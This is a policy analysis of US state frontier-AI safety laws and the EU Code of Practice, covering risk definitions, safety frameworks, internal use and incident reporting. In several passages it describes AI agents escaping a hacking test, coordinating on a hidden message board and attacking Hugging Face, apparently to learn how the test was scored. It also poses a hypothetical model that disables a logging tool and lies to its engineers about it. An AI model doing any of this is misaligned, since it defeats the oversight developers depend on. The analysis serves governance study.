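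A large fraud could count as a catastrophic risk if AI agents carried it out without supervision. If they cheated 200,000 people out of $6,000 each, the loss would be $1.2 billion, and the definition expressly includes "theft by false pretense". The state would still have to show that a fraud lasting months was a single incident. If people ran the operation day to day, the fraud would fall outside this part of the definition, as the cyberattack does.

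If officials used AI to seize power, almost no part of the definition would apply. They might use models to watch opponents, draft orders and replace staff who would have refused to carry them out. The definition does not count the loss of elected government as a harm. Even if the takeover killed 200 people, the officials would be directing the models, so the unsupervised-conduct channel would apply only if the models killed without being told to. Federal officials could also claim the exclusion for the federal government's lawful activity, even though the lawfulness of their actions would be in dispute.

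This case might qualify if the executive had secretly trained the company's model to obey him over everyone else and the model then helped him against the company, because the model would arguably have evaded its developer's control. The state would have to show that the developer is the company and not the executive who ran it. The incident would also have to cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses.

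### AI that automates AI research

Developers increasingly use their own models to help build the next ones. When AI does all of this work, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, because each model can build a more capable successor. The danger is that models become far more capable before anyone knows how to test or control them.

None of the three channels mentions AI research. A model that designs its successor on instructions from the company's engineers isn't making a weapon, committing a crime or evading control. The definition could still cover this research indirectly, because it includes a developer's "use" of a frontier model that contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model", without saying that the two must be the same model. If a developer used one model to build another, and the second escaped and killed 60 people, the use of the first would have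 contributed to a catastrophe. The developer would probably argue that the escape wasn't foreseeable when it began using the first model. That argument becomes weaker as AI does more of the research and people check less of it.

The duties on internal use provide a second route to covering automated AI research, because they include managing the risk that a model will circumvent "oversight mechanisms". Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, reads this language and the laws' references to loss of control as vague but clear references to the risks of such research. The wording supports his reading, but the duties still depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so they don't cover faster AI development as a danger by itself.

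*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, says California will need to respond to the "novel challenges" of recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI fully automating AI research and possibly causing an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about risks so that lawmakers can write better policies later. Recursive self-improvement is awkward for such a law, probably because the models may change before lawmakers can act on the evidence.

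Ball conservatively estimates that automated research could bring noticeably better models every one or two months, whereas developers had been releasing them every three or four. A developer on the standard quarterly schedule could then build up to three generations of models between its summaries to the state, and six to twelve between yearly reviews of its framework. It would publish a transparency report with each public release, but not for a model it kept inside the company.

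California may address this directly. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California describes a proposed power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and that the state could limit that share. He concedes that the plan depends on a definition of AI research that companies can't get around by relabeling. For example, a company that devoted 30,000 of its 100,000 chips to AI-run research would report 30 percent, but if it could reclassify 20,000 of them as product testing, it would report 10 percent while doing the same work.

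Ball opposes prescriptive standards for automated research, at least for now, because he doubts that officials could design good ones and expects better AI to change what is possible. (The Carnegie report, which he advised on, lists him as now working at OpenAI.) His argument is stronger against detailed rules on how to do research safely than against a requirement to report how much of the research AI does. It also assumes that lawmakers have time to wait, but Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement could become possible as soon as next summer. That forecast is highly uncertain, but if it is right, lawmakers who wait for certainty will probably act too late.

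### Europe's wider list

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. It has four risks that every developer signing its safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
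- cyber offence, including help that makes large attacks easier for human attackers;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. It would therefore cover the risk of the human-directed cyberattack, the attack on the grid and the manipulation campaign. It would also cover the hospital deaths, whether they counted as one incident or three. Its description of loss of control mentions models that improve themselves or autonomously create other models, so it covers automated AI research more directly than the American definition does.

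A seizure of power fits these four risks less clearly, because a group could use AI to take over without manipulating the public or losing control of a model. But signatories must also look for other risks, and the code lists concentration of power as an example.

This breadth makes the code less exact. A developer has to judge whether a risk is systemic, which under the AI Act depends on factors such as its effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Two careful companies could reach different answers about the same model. The American thresholds are cruder, but a company can apply them to an estimate of deaths or damage.

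### Should the list be longer?

The best argument for a short list is that lawmakers can agree on it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) labels the Illinois bill "Broadly Bipartisan", and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, presented it as a bipartisan safeguard against "a preventable catastrophe", according to Illinois Senate Democrats. Few legislators want to defend mass killing or billion-dollar cyberattacks, but they would quickly divide over manipulation and political power. The Illinois vote shows that a short list can win support from both parties, but not that adding human-directed cyberattacks would have lost that support.

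A short list should also be easier to administer. The numerical thresholds help with this, but the channels help less because "meaningful" oversight, "expert-level" assistance and "evading" control are all open to dispute. The requirement for unsupervised conduct also means that investigators would have to establish how closely criminals had supervised a model before anyone knew whether their attack counted. They would not need to do this if the law covered every cyberattack that exceeded the damage threshold and to which a frontier model materially contributed.

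The concern about free speech is more serious, but it applies mainly to manipulation. The First Amendment protects most political persuasion, including much that is false. If a state made developers reduce the risk that their models would change voters' minds, developers might block lawful political speech to be safe, and courts could well strike the requirement down. A narrower rule about undisclosed networks of automated accounts would be more likely to survive. The concern doesn't justify leaving out cyberattacks, since breaking into a computer system isn't protected speech.

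Supporters of a longer list argue that it would cover the likelier routes to disaster. Criminals and hostile governments already carry out cyberattacks and need only a more capable tool to cause a disaster, whereas an autonomous attack also requires a model to act without effective supervision. This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't yet establish which kind of attack is more likely to cause a billion-dollar loss. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols. Those examples suggest that the routes already listed are real dangers, but they don't show that human-directed cyberattacks are any less dangerous.

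The statutes already require developers to plan for human misuse involving weapons, which rejects the objection a developer might raise that it shouldn't have to answer for what criminals do with its product. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also undercuts this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. If so, there is little reason to require developers to plan for human misuse involving weapons but not cyberattacks.

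Human-directed cyberattacks are therefore the strongest candidate for inclusion. The legislatures could cover them with a short amendment that removes the supervision condition for cyberattacks and keeps it for the four crimes. They could also cover the hospital deaths by counting "a series of related incidents" as one, though courts would then have to decide what makes incidents related. To cover the power-grid attack, they would have to count economic losses or the disruption of essential services as a harm in its own right.

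Slow harm is much harder to add to the definition. A law that totaled every injury connected with a model over a year could treat a popular, fairly safe product as a catastrophe because hundreds of millions of people used it. For example, a model with 200 million users that contributed to one serious injury per 2 million users would have a total of 100 serious injuries. A fair rule would have to compare that total with the number of injuries that would have happened without the model, and developers rarely have the data to do that.

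## What developers must do about a risk they find

A large frontier developer that finds a catastrophic risk must deal with it as its own frontier AI framework describes. None of the three laws sets a minimum for what the framework must achieve, so this duty can be demanding or nearly empty, depending on what the developer wrote.

### Ten topics and no minimum

The text of SB 53 in AGORA requires only that the framework describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, which leaves the important decisions to the developer.

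| Topic | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Which ones to adopt, and how fully |
| Capability thresholds | How dangerous a model must be to cross one, and how to test for it |
| Mitigations | Which safeguards to apply after a model crosses a threshold |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Who carries it out, and whether a bad result stops the release |
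| Outside assessment | Which assessors to use, and what they may see |
| Updates | What triggers one, and how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report |
| Security of unreleased weights | Which attackers to defend against, and how strongly |
| Critical safety incidents | How staff look for them and respond |
| Internal governance | Who makes sure that staff follow the framework |
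| Internal use | Which uses to assess, and how often |

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to this design in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that a big company could write, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply.

That example is probably too extreme. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no protocols might not qualify. Courts must also interpret the act liberally in light of its purposes. But a document with weak protocols would probably qualify, because the definition sets no standard for how well they must work. In its findings, the legislature said that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't make due care a duty.

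Industry critics objected to the same omission for a different reason. Before SB 53 became law, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called it "untethered to measurable standards", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). He worried that vague duties would burden companies without improving safety.

The lack of a standard also makes frameworks harder to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework "remains legally unclear". The state can check whether a developer kept a promise to block 99 percent of dangerous requests in a specified test, but to enforce a promise of "robust safeguards", it would have to persuade a court that the safeguards weren't robust. Developers therefore have a legal reason to make vague promises,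 which may carry less risk of penalties than precise ones.

### A developer finds a biological risk

Suppose a large frontier developer plans to release a model on 1 June. In April it tests the model on 80 volunteers with no laboratory training. Of the 40 who can use the model, 14 write a workable plan for producing a dangerous virus, compared with 3 of the 40 who have only the internet. Under its framework, the company won't release a model that at least doubles novices' success rate until its safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous test requests. The current safeguards block 94 percent.

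**What it must publish.** The company doesn't have to tell the public anything in April, because its transparency report is due only when it releases the model. SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed the report's summaries of the assessment and its results must be, so the company might write that the model "gave novices substantial help with one stage of weapon development" without giving the numbers. It couldn't write that it had found no significant risk, because that would be a materially false statement.

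The public may have no time to respond, because the company can publish the report when it releases the model. The company also doesn't have to warn the state in April, because a dangerous test result isn't a critical safety incident if nobody has suffered harm and the model hasn't deceived its developer.

The company could reasonably redact the name of the virus, the steps that the volunteers got right and the requests that got past its safeguards, because these could help an attacker. It would find it harder to justify redacting the main finding. It might argue that terrorists would be drawn to a model known to be useful to them, but accepting that argument would defeat the requirement to summarize results.

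Redactions must be "necessary" for a purpose the law allows, but no official has to approve them before publication, and the company doesn't have to send the state an unredacted copy. SB 53 requires the company to keep the redacted information for five years, so the Attorney General could seek it in a later investigation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 doesn't require a company to improve its safeguards, even if the company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model the public is already using. But if the company's own framework requires better safeguards before release, the state can enforce that promise.

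Under SB 53, whether a developer may release a risky model can depend on the wording of its own framework. If the framework requires safeguards that block more than 94 percent of harmful requests, a developer that releases the model with safeguards that block only 94 percent breaks its framework and risks a civil penalty. A competitor with the same test results, whose framework says only that it will "consider additional safeguards," could consider them, decide against them and release its model lawfully. It would still have to publish a summary of what it found, and fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might stop it from releasing the model.

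### Weakening the framework

The first company could instead lower its requirement from 99 percent to 90 and release the model with the safeguards it already has. All three laws allow this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

The laws don't define what makes a justification good enough. "Our competitors have released similar models" would probably be enough, if true. The laws also don't require the company to publish the change before relying on it. If the company relaxed a rule in its framework on 20 May and released the model on 1 June, it would have until 19 June to publish the change. Customers could be using the model for 18 days while the published framework still had the stricter rule.

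The state could argue that the old framework remains binding until the company publishes a new one, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish the framework it follows. The company would reply that the 30-day period would be pointless if a change couldn't take effect before publication. The text doesn't settle this. The company also couldn't truthfully claim in a transparency report on 1 June that it had met the 99 percent requirement.

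Anthropic made a change of this kind in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also relied more on published roadmaps and risk reports.

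This is an imperfect test of SB 53, because Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The state may never have been able to enforce the old pledge. SB 53 also lets a company put its strictest promises in a voluntary policy and weaker ones in the framework that the state enforces. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents, but it doesn't stop a company from dropping a promise and honestly saying so.

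The freedom to amend also lets a company tighten its rules quickly. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If every change needed the state's approval, a company might have to wait to adopt an obvious improvement. A law could avoid this by delaying only changes that weaken a framework, although companies and regulators would sometimes disagree about which changes do.

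### Use and training before release

If the company in the example never released its model, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report about it. Under SB 53, giving outsiders the model doesn't count as a release if the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it. A developer could therefore use a model internally and have contractors test it for a year without publishing anything about that particular model.

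A model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, powers that a customer using a public chatbot would not have.

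Internal use is already substantial. Anthropic said that staff had "widely used" its Mythos model internally during the later stages of its development, and that employees using a preview version became four times as productive on average, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

SB 53 requires the developer to cover internal use in its framework and to send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing, and the law doesn't require the state to approve it.

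Suppose a developer files its summaries on the last day of each quarter. If it starts using a new model on 2 April and releases it on 28 June, the state may not receive a summary covering that use until after the release. With a six-month schedule, the wait could be twice as long. The requirement also covers only assessments the developer has made. A developer that hasn't assessed a model has nothing to summarize, though it may be breaking its own framework by not assessing it.

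Kwon and Casper identify a further problem with models that change continuously. A developer could assess a model in January, then train it daily in February and give it new tools. Each change might be minor, but together they could make the model much more capable by March. The developer decides which changes are big enough to require a new assessment, and the state receives a summary but not the underlying test results.

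The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. None of the laws defines that word, so developers can choose the measure that suits them. A developer that measures by headcount would count 3,000 employees drafting emails with a model as extensive use, but not 12 researchers letting it run experiments overnight unsupervised, which is probably more dangerous.

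The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, but the laws require a review only before release or extensive internal use, not before a developer starts or continues a training run. A model can cause harm while the developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The laws don't define "internal use", so a developer could argue that such a test doesn't count as use. That argument is weak, since the company is running the model for its own purposes, but clearer wording would remove the doubt.

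Regulators in other dangerous industries see more before a product reaches the public than AI regulators do. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The comparison is limited because regulators know far more about what makes a reactor safe than about what makes an AI model safe. Kwon and Casper also acknowledge that testing, research and everyday use overlap, so a broad rule for internal models could burden harmless experiments.

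Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures that wouldn't require the state to decide what is safe. A developer would report, among other things:

- which tasks it gives its internal models, and whether they run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days;
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews;
- how it has tested whether a model can fool the systems that monitor it;
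- who can use the models, and which uses it prohibits.

They suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders, because publication could help competitors or show attackers how to avoid the safeguards. They also warn that rivals might speed up if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal research. Outside scrutiny can be useful even without publication. David Rein of METR, which evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic agreed to that exercise, but none of the three laws would have required it to give him access.

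### The duties that lawmakers dropped

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk that their models would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training a covered model, a developer would also have needed a way to shut it down fully. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. This restriction would have covered much of the internal use that SB 53 leaves to the developer's judgment.

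ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that an early version of the bill would make developers predict a model's performance before training it and certify the prediction under penalty of perjury, though researchers didn't fully understand what existing models could do. Legislators later removed the perjury provision and settled on reasonable care, but Newsom vetoed the bill. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, although Newsom's proposals of November 2026 would bring back part of the idea.

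New York came closer to keeping a safety standard. The RAISE Act as passed required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", as summarized in Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. It also barred large developers from releasing a model that would create such a risk, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

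The release ban never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, Cooley reports. The March 2026 amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed the original article and replaced it with the current one, which has no release ban.

Under the original act, the company with the virus results couldn't have escaped the ban by lowering its own threshold from 99 percent to 90. A court would have asked whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. One way to answer comes from negligence law, in which a precaution is generally worth taking if

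cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose better safeguards would cost $2 million a year and eliminate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 5,000 people. They would prevent an average of half a death a year. At $13 million per life, roughly the value that US agencies use, the expected harm without the safeguards is $6.5 million a year, so releasing the model without them would be unreasonable. If the true probability were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $650,000 and releasing the model without them would be reasonable, but developers can rarely estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten.

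This uncertainty supports the objection in Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the original bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what was unreasonable. The objection probably overstates the attorney general's power, since a court would have made the final decision. But before release, a company would still have had to guess what the attorney general and then a court would consider unreasonable.

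New York could restore some detail through regulations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority. The department could probably specify what a framework must explain. A rule prohibiting dangerous releases would be much easier to challenge, because the legislature repealed that same ban.

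### Should the law set a safety floor?

A safety floor is a minimum that every framework would have to meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that without one, the law holds companies to their promises but can't stop a careless company from promising little. It accepts SB 53 as a first step for California but considers it inadequate as a national law. It proposed that federal agencies turn the industry's best practices into minimum standards. It also cited the RAISE Act, as originally passed, as an example of a law with a floor, but New York removed that floor four months later.

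The main reply is that governments don't yet know enough to write good standards. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The paper presents SB 53's evidence-gathering as a way out, because companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies verify it. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

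Bailey's argument is strong against detailed rules but weaker against a general duty of reasonable care. If a state had required developers to pass a particular biology test, new models might have made the test useless within a year. Courts have applied the duty of reasonable care to new technologies from railroads to medical devices without a new statute each time. But that flexibility creates uncertainty, since a company may not learn what reasonable care required until after it has released a model and somebody has sued.

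The case for starting with transparency also depends on verification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which introduced the "trust but verify" approach in 2025, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry's distortion of public understanding. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led that report and co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, so the two aren't independent endorsements. He has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies that SB 53 regulates, though this doesn't refute his argument.

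The two sides disagree more about what to do while the evidence is thin than about the long term. Supporters of a minimum standard think a rough one is better than none, because a single catastrophe could kill thousands of people. Supporters of disclosure think a bad standard could divert safety staff to useless compliance work and be hard to repeal. Both could be right about different risks. A minimum standard seems more feasible for biological weapons, where developers already test whether their models help and have well-known safeguards, than for loss of control, where researchers still disagree about what to measure.

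Published frameworks could provide some of the missing evidence if researchers compared the dates of their amendments with those of major releases. The case for a floor would be much stronger if companies repeatedly weakened a rule shortly before releasing a model that would have broken it. It would also be stronger if transparency reports showed companies releasing models with serious known risks and weak safeguards.

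The case for relying on disclosure alone would be stronger if companies improved weak frameworks after publishing them, even without a legal minimum. Outside experts could test this by scoring every company's framework against the same criteria each year. The case for waiting to set a minimum would also be stronger if competent evaluators tested the same model and disagreed widely about how dangerous it was, because any standard written now would then rest partly on guesswork.

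Outsiders can't make these comparisons for developers' internal use of their models, because the summaries that developers send to the state are confidential. A state official may be able to tell whether developers are becoming more careful with unreleased models, but the public will have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

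## What must be reported when something goes wrong

All three laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But most kinds of incident count only once someone has died or been injured, so a developer can lose control of a model or its weights without having to report it.

### The four kinds of incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA requires developers to report theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer wouldn't have to report an employee who secretly retrained a model to obey him if no one was hurt. A theft could become reportable months later if the thieves used the model to hurt someone, but the developer would first have to learn of the injury and trace it to the stolen model.

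The same condition applies to loss of control, though the injury doesn't have to be serious. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its control, took over a warehouse robot and broke one worker's wrist, but probably wouldn't have to report one that escaped and copied the medical records of 3 million people.

The law also requires reporting of harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The state would be unlikely to need a report to learn of a disaster that large, but it might need one to learn that an AI model had contributed.

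Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that doesn't have to cause harm, but it must subvert the developer's controls or monitoring and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Suppose a model that writes code for its developer switches off a logging tool and then tells the engineers that the tool is still running. The model has deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring, so the only remaining question is whether the episode shows a greater risk of catastrophe. If the tool was slowing down the model's work, the developer could reasonably treat the episode as a nuisance. That view would be much harder to defend if the model had then copied its own weights to an outside server. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn of the episode.

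A model that breaks through a security barrier without misleading its developer doesn't fit this category. Neither does a model that deceives only a customer or another company.

California's lawmakers chose the injury requirement deliberately. The State Assembly committee analysis lists the amendments that narrowed the bill, including one that limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

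The requirement also weakens the 24-hour rule for emergencies, which applies only to critical safety incidents. If an escaped model is about to switch off a hospital's ventilators but hasn't hurt anyone yet, there may be no critical safety incident, so SB 53 may not require the developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours, though any sensible developer would call the police anyway.

### When the clock starts

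The New York and Illinois acts list the same four kinds of incident in almost the same words. They differ from California's mainly in how soon a developer must report and to whom.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
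| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer finds evidence in its logs that its model probably caused a fatal accident, then spends two weeks confirming it. In Illinois the report would be due three days after the developer found the evidence, because that evidence supports a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, which would make the report due 29 days after it found the evidence.

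New York nearly adopted California's rule. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline that would have applied only once an incident had definitely occurred, but legislative leaders negotiated the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief standard.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois deadline as matching New York's. The number of hours is the same, but New York's wording is more ambiguous. It counts from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief, so a developer could claim that it may wait until it has made a formal determination. A court would probably reject this claim, because the reasonable-belief standard would then have almost no effect. Illinois avoids the problem by not mentioning a determination.

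A reasonable belief helps when the facts are uncertain, but it doesn't widen what counts as a reportable incident. If a developer knows that its model broke into another company and that nobody was hurt, the faster deadline makes no difference.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to KQED, OpenAI attributed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to several models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". The models, running as agents that can carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

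METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. News reports, however, generally said that the agents wanted to cheat on the test; Fortune (2026), for example, reported that they were looking for information that would let them do so.

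California didn't require a report of the attack, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would have received it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. This is strong evidence of how the office reads the law, but it isn't a court ruling, and the Attorney General could disagree.

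Snow's conclusion seems right for three of the four kinds of incident. No deaths, injuries, or property damage anywhere near $1 billion have come to light. The conclusion is less certain for deception. The Institute for Law & AI says it "seems far from clear" whether the attack triggered mandatory reporting under the existing laws.

The state could argue that the agents, which were meant to be isolated, subverted OpenAI's monitoring by coordinating on a hidden message board. OpenAI could answer that the agents broke through a barrier without deceiving anyone. Some of the agents' messages might settle this, for instance if the agents discussed how to hide the attack from OpenAI's staff.

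The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking. The state would still have to show that the agents' behavior demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an unauthorized attack, which is good evidence that a much larger attack is possible, but it doesn't prove that such an attack would cause a billion dollars in damage.

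If the attack had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI knew about it. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Counting from that date, SB 53 would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report. New York and Illinois would have required a report by 23 July, because finding its agents "likely" responsible would have supported a reasonable belief.

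OpenAI told the public within days, well before a California report would have been due. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI also sent the state a voluntary report. But the victim had detected the attack before OpenAI linked it to its own test. **None of the deadlines starts until the developer knows enough, so a developer that monitors its models poorly can take longer to report.** Even large developers decide in their own frameworks how closely to monitor their models.

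### Two other cases from 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations during testing, three of them according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly and that the breaches dated back to April. One model also released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

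SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report these breaches either, since there were no known injuries. The argument that the models used deception also looks weaker than in OpenAI's case. If a faulty setup let the models reach real computers during a hacking exercise, they may have attacked those computers without trying to mislead Anthropic. The argument would be stronger if the models had recognized that the targets were real and concealed this from the company.

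If Anthropic had been required to report the breaches, the 15 days would have started when it discovered each one. For a breach in April that the company found on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, more than three months after the breach happened. No report to the Office of Emergency Services about these breaches is publicly known. Snow's statement concerned only the attack on Hugging Face.

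In June 2026, an AI system reportedly accessed an Australian Medicare portal, where the possible harm was to patients' records. Reading or copying health records isn't bodily injury, however many people it affects. Changing them could lead to an injury, for example if a doctor relied on an altered allergy record, but the developer would have to report it only if the incident also involved a loss of control or a theft or alteration of the model's weights. No such injury is publicly known, and neither is any report to California. The portal's location in Australia wouldn't matter, because SB 53's definition of an incident isn't limited by where the harm occurs.

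If the same events happened in 2027, the laws in New York and Illinois would probably produce the same results as California's. They would require a company that concluded its case was reportable to file much sooner, but would give a company that concluded otherwise no more reason to file than it has now.

### Who sees a report

SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or describe any steps taken to prevent a repeat. If it learns more after filing, it "may" send an amended report, so a company that reports one injured person and later finds 40 isn't clearly required to correct its report.

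Members of the public can file reports too. Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack to California, although it would have had to explain why the attack counted as a critical safety incident. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. None of the three frontier-AI laws requires the state or the developer to tell the public about a particular incident.

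They don't require the developer to tell the victim either. Data breach laws can require a company to notify its customers if someone steals their personal information, but that duty generally falls on the company that held the data. If that company hasn't noticed the break-in, its customers may never hear of it, even if the AI developer knows what its model took.

The public gets only the anonymized annual summary, and California's first isn't due yet. The duty begins on 1 January 2027, but SB 53 doesn't say the summary must be ready by then, so it could plausibly come later that year. It will cover only critical safety incidents that the state has reviewed, so it may not include the attack on Hugging Face. If there were only one or two incidents in a year, officials would also struggle to describe them usefully without revealing the company involved. New York and Illinois will also recommend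 changes to the law, but not until 2028 and probably 2029.

A provision on federal rules could reduce the reporting California receives. The state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. New York has a similar provision, but it requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report. California's lack of such a requirement looks like an oversight. The omission has little practical effect while there is no federal frontier-AI statute, but it could matter a great deal if Congress passed one.

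### Near misses and Europe's tiers

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that this is consistent with safety research in other fields, but it doesn't claim its definition is ready for use in law. Under the three state laws, a developer has to report a near miss only if it involves a particular kind of deception. If a model tried to escape and failed because an engineer happened to notice, the state would probably not hear about it, even if every other developer had the same weakness.

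CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice as setting deadlines by severity. That is accurate, but SB 53 has only two levels, and the faster one applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. The Code has four levels, with the time running from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
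- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

Under the Code, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, with the first report due by 25 July. A theft of weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The Code therefore covers more incidents than the state laws, but it allows 10 days to report a death, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

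After the first report, Europe also requires the developer to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, followed by a final report within 60 days. The first report can be rough because the developer will have to correct it. However, the reports go to regulators, not the public, and the four levels leave out most near misses. For example, a model's failed escape attempt that causes no breach doesn't clearly fit any level.

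### Should developers report more, and sooner?

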